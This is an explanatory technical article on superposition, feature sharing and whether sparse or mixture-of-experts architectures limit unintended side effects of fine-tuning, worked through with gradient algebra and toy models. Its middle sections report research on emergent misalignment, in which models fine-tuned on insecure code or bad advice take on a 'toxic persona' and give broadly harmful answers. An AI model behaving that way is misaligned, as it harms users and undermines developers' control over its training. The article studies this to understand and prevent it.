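# Weight-sparse and modular architectures as a way to reduce feature sharing in training

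## Feature sharing, off-target change and three kinds of sparsity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's output on example data. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so training a network on one task often changes how it performs others. One proposed cause is feature sharing, in which the network represents many properties of its input with the same neurons, weights or directions, so an adjustment meant for one property also affects the others. If that is the cause, training should produce fewer unintended changes in a network with less feature sharing.

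Researchers might reduce feature sharing by forcing most weights to zero, keeping most neurons inactive on any one input, or splitting layers into separate sub-networks called experts. They mostly developed these designs for other reasons, such as to make networks easier to understand or reduce the compute needed to run them, so it is a separate question whether the designs also limit the side effects of training.

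### Neurons, the residual stream and features

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

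$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, MLP, works on each token separately and contains the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, sums the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a second set of weights determines how much it adds to each number in the residual stream. All layers pass information to one another through this single fixed-width vector.

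A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, model each feature as a direction in activation space. If features $1, 2, 3, \dots$ have strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ and directions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$. This is a working assumption, and Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

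### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so if a network represents a third feature there, some of the feature directions must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the three arrows have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is their inner product, which is found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. It is $-\tfrac12$ for any two of these colours and would be 0 if they were at right angles. Taking a vector's inner product with the green direction and applying ReLU gives the amount of green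 it contains.

| Features present | Activation vector | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When red appears alone, it makes the other two readings negative. ReLU sets these to zero, so the readout is exact. When red and green appear together, each is read at half strength. When all three appear together, they cancel, and no readout could distinguish the result from an empty input. These effects of one feature on another are called interference, and they occur because the features' directions or weights overlap.

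The overlap of one half is the best anyone can do here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the general floor: with $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

which is ½ for three directions in two dimensions. The floor drops quickly in larger spaces. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03. Actual arrangements need not reach the floor, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

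### Why a network shares

Training can produce interference, even though interference reduces accuracy, because most features are rare. Few sentences are about dogs, few are in French, and very few are both. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features and a single dimension. Let each feature be present (value 1) on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the other. The network could give the whole dimension to one feature and treat the other as always absent, for an average squared error of $p$. Or it could store one feature as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. The readout then fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs. It misses both features on those inputs, so the average error is $2p^2$. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Sharing gives a lower error than storing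 only one feature whenever $p$ is below one half.

When a network has limited width and many rare features to represent, training it to predict well tends to favor packing those features together. Packing harms prediction more when the features often occur together.

Some overlap between features may also be useful. *King* and *queen* have related meanings, and a network that gives them similar directions can apply what it learns about one to the other. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that methods that force features apart may distort concepts when the overlap reflects a real relation in meaning. An architecture that eliminated all sharing would probably generalize worse, so the aim is to remove only the sharing between unrelated features.

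### Shared neurons, shared directions, shared weights

Feature sharing is visible in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that polysemantic neurons are common in artificial and biological networks, and that attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part) are also polysemantic.

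Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features at right angles are each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still have zero overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue for defining superposition by directions rather than neurons. The distinction matters most in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't favor any particular set of axes. In the feed-forward layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

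Weights can be shared too. A circuit is the subset of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Sharing at this level matters most directly for training, because training changes the weights. Gradients, which give the direction in which to move each weight during training, determine how a change made for one feature affects another through a shared weight.

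### Off-target change

Off-target change is a change in behaviour that the training data did not specify. It matters most in fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller dataset.

One long-known form of off-target change is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In language models, it typically appears as a drop in general ability after fine-tuning on a specialist field such as medicine, finance or law, as *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) describes.

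A newer case is emergent misalignment, in which broad harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved in concerning ways on matters unrelated to coding.

Whether a change counts as off-target depends partly on what the developer intended. If fine-tuning on polite English answers also makes the model's German answers more polite, most developers will be pleased. The mechanism may well be the same as in the unwelcome cases, which is one more reason to expect that reducing feature sharing would also lose some useful generalization.

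### Weight sparsity

Barez and colleagues argue that superposition comes from what an architecture permits. If they are right, a designer can try to prevent it by changing the architecture. "Sparse" in this literature means "mostly zero", and designs differ in what they make zero.

Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero. The zeros are the same for every input, so those connections do not exist. In a dense model, a neuron reads nearly all positions of a residual stream of width 1,000. If only one weight in a hundred is nonzero, it reads about ten. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They argue that having so few connections discourages the model from spreading one concept over many positions or using more neurons for it than necessary.

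All layers still share the residual stream. Gao and colleagues limit what each neuron can read from it and write to it, but they do not directly force the stream itself to be sparse. A surviving weight can also still serve two circuits. Weight sparsity leaves fewer places where features can overlap, but whether they still overlap there has to be measured.

### Activation sparsity

Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one input. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by input-dependent zeros in the network's hidden states, so a neuron that is inactive on one token may be active on the next. The weights can all be nonzero. Two features that never occur together can therefore use exactly the same neurons, and the network will still look sparse on each input.

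Activation sparsity is different from the rarity of features, which papers on superposition also call sparsity. Sparse activations are a property of the network, whereas rare features are a property of the data and let the network pack many features together with little interference. Neither kind of sparsity guarantees the other. For example, a rare feature can activate hundreds of neurons when it does appear.

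### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts (MoE) switches whole blocks of neurons on or off. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) introduced the version that current models build on. A dense transformer layer has one feed-forward part, while an MoE layer has $N$, called experts ($E_1, \dots, E_N$), each with its own weights. A small component called the router picks $k$ experts for each token.

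1. The router computes one score per expert from the token's vector $x$. In open-weight models, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the standard router is a single linear map, $s = W_r x + b_r$.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1: $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.
3. The router keeps the set $K$ of the $k$ experts with the largest $p_i$. The others do not run.
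4. The layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, weighted by their scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j}$$

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k = 2$, the softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two experts run, with their weights rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists other designs that use a sigmoid (which scores each expert independently) instead of the softmax, or that skip the rescaling and set $g_i = p_i$.

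Routing sparsity is the share of experts active per token, and a smaller share means sparser routing. A layer that runs 8 of its 128 experts has a share of one sixteenth. Released models have large pools of experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2.

Much of an MoE is still shared across tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes how every token passes through the same attention weights before it reaches the router. All tokens also use the same router, and every expert writes to the same residual stream. Many models add shared experts that run on every token, and *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) includes them in its description of the standard layer. Each expert is also a small dense network, with no constraint on how tightly its own features are packed.

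An MoE is therefore weight-dense. Gao and colleagues distinguish their own models from MoEs on this basis, explaining that nearly all of an MoE's weights are nonzero and the router only leaves most of them out of the computation for a given token. The experts in a layer can be viewed as one very wide feed-forward network whose neurons switch on and off in blocks, which makes an MoE a coarse form of activation sparsity controlled by a learned router.

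The usual training objective doesn't assign subjects to experts either, so any division of labour by topic has to emerge by itself. Wang and colleagues give this objective as the error in predicting the next token plus auxiliary terms, one of which rewards spreading tokens evenly over the experts.

### Two claims

The case for sparse and modular architectures combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that these architectures reduce sharing, so that fewer unrelated features use the same neurons, weights or directions. The second is that reduced sharing limits off-target change.

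An MoE might route tokens to separate experts without reducing feature sharing, because each expert could still pack in as many unrelated features as a dense model's single block. Conversely, an architecture might separate features and fine-tuning might still change unrelated behaviour, if overlap was not the main cause. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, treat it as an open question whether overlapping features are more prone to forgetting, and suspect that the answer depends on how strongly the network represents those features.

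Emergent misalignment shows why the second claim is more doubtful. Suppose a model has a single clean feature for "give the user something harmful" and uses it in coding, medicine and casual talk. Training on insecure code would strengthen that feature and change behaviour in all three areas, without any interference between different features. Sparser weights would not prevent this, and neither would separate experts if the feature is in a part of the model that processes every token. Actual cases may not work like this. Nature Asia's summary of the work by Betley and colleagues said that how the behaviour spreads across tasks remained unclear.

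Testing a claim about feature sharing requires looking inside the network and counting or comparing what its neurons, weights and directions do. Testing a claim about off-target change requires training the network on something and measuring what else changes, ideally in models that differ in sharing and little else. Finding that an MoE forgets less than a dense model is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that reduced sharing is the cause, because the MoE may also have more parameters or receive smaller updates per expert.

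## The gradient argument: how an update to one feature changes others

For the simplest network, a single linear layer, a few lines of algebra give the off-target change from one training step. Repeating the algebra for each kind of sparsity shows when sparsity reduces or increases that change.

### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $y = Wx$. Suppose a developer trains it on a single input, $A$. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient with respect to the output is a vector $e$, the error signal. By the chain rule, the weight from input position $k$ to output neuron $i$ has gradient $e_i A_k$. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, with step size $\eta$:

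$$\Delta W = -\eta\, e A^\top$$

The output on another input, $B$, therefore changes by

$$\Delta W\, B = -\eta\, e\,(A \cdot B)$$

where $A \cdot B$ is the dot product, another name for the inner product. On $A$ itself the change is $-\eta\, e\,(A \cdot A)$. Dividing the first change by the second gives an off-target ratio:

$$r = \frac{A \cdot B}{A \cdot A}$$

At a ratio of 1, the output on $B$ moves as far as the output on $A$. At 0 it doesn't move, and at a negative ratio it moves the opposite way. The ratio is more informative than the raw change on $B$ because training usually continues until the output on $A$ is right. If an architecture halves both changes, training just takes twice as many steps.

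The vectors $A = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = (0.8, 0.6)$ both have length 1, and their dot product is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$. A gradient step that raises a neuron's output on $A$ by 1 therefore also raises its output on $B$ by 0.96, whether or not the developer wanted the output on $B$ to change.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived nearly the same ratio for knowledge editing, in which a developer changes single facts by rewriting one feed-forward matrix directly. Their version first rescales the inputs by how the model's stored facts vary together. They measured the ratio between pairs of facts in GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and several Llama models and found overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, a few were large, and larger models had less overlap. Common editing methods ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of edits, and Hu and colleagues attribute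 this to the small overlaps adding up.

### Many layers

In a deep network the same reasoning holds for small steps, with gradients in place of inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general formula from Ren and Sutherland for how a step on $A$ changes the log-probabilities of the outputs on $B$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(B) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(B)\, \mathcal{K}(B, A)\, \mathcal{G}(A)$$

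Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the error signal on $A$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the network's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. The middle term, $\mathcal{K}$, multiplies the gradient of the raw outputs on $B$ by their gradient on $A$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls it the similarity term. It reduces to $A \cdot B$ for one linear layer, but for a whole network it sums contributions from every weight, so making one layer sparse can remove only that layer's contributions.

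Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes Adam's first step as using only the sign of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. That would raise the ratio in the example from 0.96 to 1. A weight with zero gradient still does not move on that step. The sizes below are therefore approximate for real training, but the zeros are more reliable.

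### Separate experts

In a mixture of experts, $A$ changes only the experts that the router picks for it. Suppose each expert $i$ is a linear layer and contributes to the output with router weight $g_i$. A step on $A$ then changes expert $i$ in proportion to $g_i(A)$, and that change affects $B$ in proportion to $g_i(B)$. With the routing held fixed, the ratio becomes

$$r = \frac{A \cdot B}{A \cdot A} \times \frac{\sum_i g_i(A)\, g_i(B)}{\sum_i g_i(A)^2}$$

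If the two inputs have no expert in common, the second factor is zero, however similar the inputs are. If they use the same experts with the same weights, the factor is 1 and the experts don't change the ratio. Partial overlap gives a value in between. Suppose $A$ uses two experts with weights 0.73 and 0.27, and $B$ uses the second expert at 0.73 and a third at 0.27. The second factor is then about 0.33, which reduces the ratio in the example from 0.96 to 0.31.

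The benefit depends on the router. Standard routers are linear, so they tend to give similar vectors similar scores. The pairs of inputs that overlap most are therefore the most likely to go to the same expert.

The zero also applies only to the weights inside the experts. Training on $A$ still changes the parts of the model that every token uses, and those parts also process $B$. A change to the router can even send $B$ to an expert that training on $A$ has modified.

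### Disjoint active neurons

For the matrix leading out of the feed-forward neurons, the inputs in the ratio are the neurons' activations, so only neurons active on both $A$ and $B$ contribute. For the matrix leading into them, a ReLU neuron that is inactive on $A$ gets no gradient, and one that is inactive on $B$ stays at zero after a small enough change. If $A$ and $B$ activate entirely different neurons, a small enough update to either matrix from training on $A$ doesn't change the layer's output on $B$.

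Inputs that share only some of their active neurons are partly protected from each other's updates. Suppose each input activates a random 50 of 1,000 neurons, all equally strongly. Two inputs then share 2.5 active neurons on average, which gives a ratio of 0.05 in the outgoing matrix. With 500 active neurons, the ratio would be 0.5. A low count only helps if inputs that should stay separate activate different neurons. If the same 50 neurons were active on every input, the ratio could be 1.

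### Weight masks

Weight sparsity works differently because the missing connections are the same for every input. If a neuron reads only the positions in a set $S$, its ratio counts only those positions:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} A_k B_k}{\sum_{k \in S} A_k^2}$$

The mask removes terms from the bottom of the fraction as well as the top, so the ratio can go either way. For the two inputs above, with a step of size 1:

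| Positions the neuron reads | Change on A | Change on B | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| first only | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.33 |
| second only | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

A neuron that reads only the first position changes more on $B$ than on $A$, the input it is learning from. To raise its output on $A$ by 1, its one remaining weight has to grow by $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. The first position of $B$ is 0.8, so the output on $B$ rises by $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$.

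Masks can also create off-target change that a dense neuron would not have. If $B$ is instead $(0.8, -0.6)$, it is at right angles to $A$, and a dense neuron has a ratio of zero because $0.48$ and $-0.48$ cancel. A neuron that reads only the first position loses the $-0.48$ term, and its ratio is again 1.33. This matters for superposition, where nearly perpendicular feature directions often have small dot products because positive and negative terms cancel across many positions.

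A random mask keeps, on average, the same share of the sums in the numerator and denominator, so ratios scatter around the dense value instead of falling. Dropping the positions that both inputs use lowers the ratio. With $A = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $B = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, a dense neuron has a ratio of 0.36. A neuron that reads only the first position has a ratio of 0, and one that reads only the second has a ratio of 1.

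So weight sparsity limits off-target change only if different features use different inputs. In the algebra, $A$ and $B$ are fixed, but a network trained with a mask from the start may learn to place its features in different positions. Any benefit of weight sparsity would have to come mainly from that rearrangement.

### From inputs to features

The output of a layer is itself a mixture of features. Suppose training on $A$ pushes the output along the direction $d_{\text{target}}$ of some target feature. Reading off another feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction $d_j$ gives its change on input $B$:

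$$\Delta f_j(B) \propto (A \cdot B)\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{target}} \rangle$$

The first factor measures how strongly the update reaches $B$, and the second measures how much of feature $j$ comes with it. Separate experts and disjoint neurons reduce the first factor, but if an update still reaches $B$, they don't reduce the overlap between features in the residual stream.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, use the second factor to explain emergent misalignment. They start from the activation vector directly and assume that fine-tuning moves it by $\alpha\, d_{\text{target}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Feature $j$ then changes by

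$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{target}} \rangle$$

For directions of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.2, strengthening the target feature by 1 strengthens feature $j$ by 0.2. If the target feature represents insecure code and a nearby feature represents toxic language, training on insecure code would make the model more toxic without any toxic training data.

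### Insecure code and toxic text in language models

To test this, Minegishi and colleagues took feature directions in real models from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools that researchers train on a finished model to split its activations into many rarely active features, each with its own direction. They picked the 100 SAE features whose activity best distinguished insecure from secure code, and used the same method to pick 100 each for secure code and toxic text. For each group of code features, they averaged the highest cosines with the toxic features. Separately, they fine-tuned the models on each kind of code and counted misaligned answers to eight general questions, such as "What is your wish?". Before fine-tuning, the models gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

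| Model | Insecure–toxic cosine | Secure–toxic cosine | Misaligned after insecure code | Misaligned after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |

Insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were in every model, including the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, where insecure code led to 81 misaligned answers and secure code to 11. The secure-code cosines are about what chance would give. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the closest of 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.05, and the insecure-code cosine is four times that.

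The misalignment counts fit the gradient argument less well. In Gemma-2 2B, secure code produced more than half as many misaligned answers as insecure code, though its features were no closer to toxic features than random directions are. Llama had the highest cosine but gave fewer misaligned answers than the two smaller Gemma models. Incorrect health, career and legal advice gave Gemma-2 2B cosines of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280, only slightly above the cosine for insecure code. Yet they produced three to four times as many misaligned answers as insecure code did. Angles between features may contribute to misalignment, but something else evidently matters a great deal.

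Minegishi and colleagues also used the cosines to filter training data. They removed the half of the samples closest to toxic features from a mixture of secure and insecure code, then fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a drop of 34.5%. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a language model rated most dangerous left 59. In Gemma-2 9B, filtering by proximity reduced the count from 62 to 27, compared with 53 for random removal.

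A filter that only detected insecure code would also reduce misalignment, so this result alone doesn't establish that the angles matter. But the filtered model predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half, which is some evidence that the filter didn't remove most of the insecure samples.

### What the cosines leave open

The authors describe their analysis as "primarily correlational". They did not move two features closer together or further apart and check whether misalignment followed. Filtering is an intervention, but it changes the data and leaves the angles between features in the original model unchanged.

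Their derivation also assumes that the same SAE directions describe the model before and after fine-tuning, so it misses any change in the directions themselves. Chen, Zhu and Wang argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) that such changes are the main way fine-tuning damages general abilities. When two features rarely occur together in broad training data, the model keeps their directions nearly perpendicular. In narrow data the same features may nearly always occur together, and a model with limited space then does better by merging them into one direction halfway between. After that, an ordinary input that contains only the first feature is represented as half of each. This interference would appear even if the cosine between the original directions were zero. The argument is mostly theoretical and relies on an idealized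 set of weights with exactly one row per feature.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that tasks can be separated by weights. Weights serve many features, so freezing or partitioning them can't fully isolate one feature. Even when two updates are perpendicular in weight space, they can interact through the network's nonlinear functions. Only neurons that are inactive for one of the tasks would avoid this interaction.

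A more basic problem is that we can't tell from a cosine why two features overlap. Suppose insecure code and toxic text each have a separate direction, plus a shared component with weight 0.46 for something like bad intent. Their cosine would be $0.46^2 \approx 0.21$, the value measured in Gemma-2 2B. Two unrelated features that the model had packed together for lack of space could have the same cosine. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the model places the two features near each other because people discussing insecure code online may often use hostile language, which is itself partly an explanation about meaning.

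### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) propose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning strengthens one feature that many behaviours genuinely use. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice and insecure code, then measured which of 2.1 million SAE features had become more active on general questions. They used steering to test each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

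The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts asking the model to play such a character. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment tests detected nothing at that level.

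In Wang and colleagues' explanation of the spread, the model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice about cars, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely and reduces the loss. Because the same character also recommends crimes and insults people, those behaviours become more likely too.

This is the single shared feature imagined earlier, and removing superposition would not stop updates from spreading through it. A layer might have three monosemantic inputs, for "code", "medicine" and "a reckless character is speaking". A coding example is then $A = (1, 0, 1)$ and a medical question is $B = (0, 1, 1)$. The features are at right angles and none share a neuron, but $A \cdot B = 1$ and $A \cdot A = 2$, so half of any change made on the coding example carries over to the medical question.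 A neuron connected only to "code" would carry over none of the change, while one connected only to the reckless character would carry over all of it. There is no obvious reason why sparse training would produce the first rather than the second, since a single feature that explains many behaviours needs few connections.

Sparse and modular designs could therefore reduce accidental overlap, but they would leave a common cause in place unless they also forced the model to learn a separate copy of it for each subject.

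### Evidence that separates the two

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier steering experiments in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea of learned characters. But steering by itself can't rule out the geometric account, because adding one direction to the activations also strengthens every feature that overlaps with it.

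Comparing models trained on different subjects is more informative, because if misalignment spread through accidental neighbours, bad medical advice and bad sports advice would probably affect different features, since their neighbours would differ. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three models. In the financial model, restoring the original outputs of the five selected heads reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%, while restoring random heads did not reduce it (55.3%). In the medical model, misalignment fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%. The test used only nine prompts.

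*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that different narrow harmful tasks produce similar weight updates. If these updates have a common cause that runs through the attention heads, using separate experts would not divide it.

Nadaf looked for the common cause before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers preceded by instructions describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The main directions of difference had an overlap score of 0.513 across four subjects, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

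That result is strong evidence that a few specific directions matter, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. The intervention may have stopped it from playing a bad character at all, without isolating how the behaviour spreads. Preventing certain weight matrices from changing along the same directions had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% against 26.7%. Fine-tuning can apparently reach an existing persona without writing to it directly, which makes it less likely that controlling a few weights would contain the change.

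The same study also found considerable coupling that the persona account doesn't explain. Nadaf measured how far the first training step on various texts would push the model towards misaligned answers. Harmless chat pushed it slightly more than insecure code did. When the code was identical and only the stated purpose differed, malicious framing increased the push by only about 7%. This general push could be accidental overlap, and might also help explain why secure code produced misaligned answers in the Gemma models. All of these measurements come from a single model.

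In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested the other factor in the formula, the overlap between inputs. They compared the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on training and evaluation prompts before fine-tuning. When the two sets of activations overlapped more, fine-tuning shifted them in more similar directions. This supports the dot-product argument in a large model, but both accounts predict it, because prompts can overlap through accidental packing or through a feature they actually share.

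The convergence across subjects and the effect of removing a few directions suggest that emergent misalignment comes mainly from a common cause, though accidental overlap may add a smaller, less specific effect. Interference between unrelated facts, as in the editing experiments, has no obvious common cause. If the gradient argument is right, sparse and modular designs should therefore reduce forgetting more than they reduce emergent misalignment.

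## Toy models: whether separate experts pack fewer features together

According to the gradient argument, separate experts limit off-target change between two features only if the features are in different experts. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. In a toy model, researchers generate the features themselves, train a very small network on them and see directly from its weights how the features are packed.

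### A narrow layer with known features

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard toy model. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is often zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The bias $b$ is a learned constant, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference. The loss weights the squared error on each feature by an importance that the researchers choose.

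The length of $W_i$ is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. A second measure, feature dimensionality, gives the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. Each of the three colours from the earlier example overlaps each of the other two by $-\tfrac12$, so it gets $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ of a dimension. The three shares add up to the two dimensions available. Two features in opposite directions get half a dimension each.

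### Ignoring, isolating or overlapping a feature

A trained network can ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own or overlap it with others. Take the earlier case of two features and one dimension, now with random values and unequal importance. Each feature is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and the second has importance $r$, where the first has 1 and $r$ is smaller. Leaving out the bias, the losses are easy to work out:

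- Ignoring the second feature costs $rp/3$, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac13$.
- Storing the two in opposite directions costs nothing when only one is present. When both are, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is $\tfrac16$. The cost is $p^2(1+r)/6$.

Overlapping is therefore better when $p$ is below $2r/(1+r)$. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 18%. As $p$ falls below the threshold, the second feature's length in the better arrangement jumps from 0 to 1.

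Elhage and colleagues found boundaries like this in trained networks and called them phase changes. They also published a comment by Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved the two-feature case exactly and found that one of the transitions is smooth, so even dense toy models do not always switch abruptly.

Overlap that barely increases prediction error can still cause off-target change in training. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension and never occur together, the ReLU removes all the interference between them. But a later neuron that takes this dimension as input receives $+1$ for one feature and $-1$ for the other, which is an off-target ratio of $-1$. A training step that raises the neuron's input on the first feature lowers it by the same amount on the second. Placing the features in separate experts would remove this coupling.

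Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models would have less superposition. In a dense network, every neuron uses compute on every input, so reserving one for a rare feature is wasteful. If only active neurons used compute, a network could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more compute. An MoE partly meets this condition, since neurons specific to German don't have to run on French text.

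### Adding experts and a router

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this prediction in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by replacing the single narrow layer with $E$ narrow layers, called experts. Each expert has its own matrix $W^e$ and bias $b^e$, which it uses to compress the whole input into $m$ dimensions and reconstruct it. A standard router picks $k$ experts for each input, and the network sums their weighted reconstructions. In the main comparison, the training loss included only reconstruction error, with no term to balance the load across experts.

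They mostly matched total parameters, so the experts together had as many hidden dimensions as the dense model. This is a stricter test than Elhage and colleagues had in mind. They argued that an MoE can have more neurons than a dense model for the same compute, but here it has the same number and uses only some of them on each input.

### Twenty features in six dimensions

The smallest of these comparisons uses 20 features, each present on 10% of inputs and 0.7 times as important as the one before. The dense model has six dimensions. The MoE has three experts with two dimensions each and runs one expert per input. Both have $6 \times 20 = 120$ weights in their feature matrices.

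Chaudhari and colleagues found that the two models stored roughly the same number of features, about ten in the dense model and eight across the MoE's experts, but the features interfered with each other much less in the experts. In both models, the features' dimensionalities added up to roughly the number of dimensions available, so each feature had on average about 0.6 of a dimension in the dense model and 0.75 in the MoE.

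In a table of overlaps between all the experts' features, only entries for features in the same expert can be nonzero, so the table is block-diagonal. When one expert runs at a time, this follows from the design, because the network never adds one expert's activations to another's.

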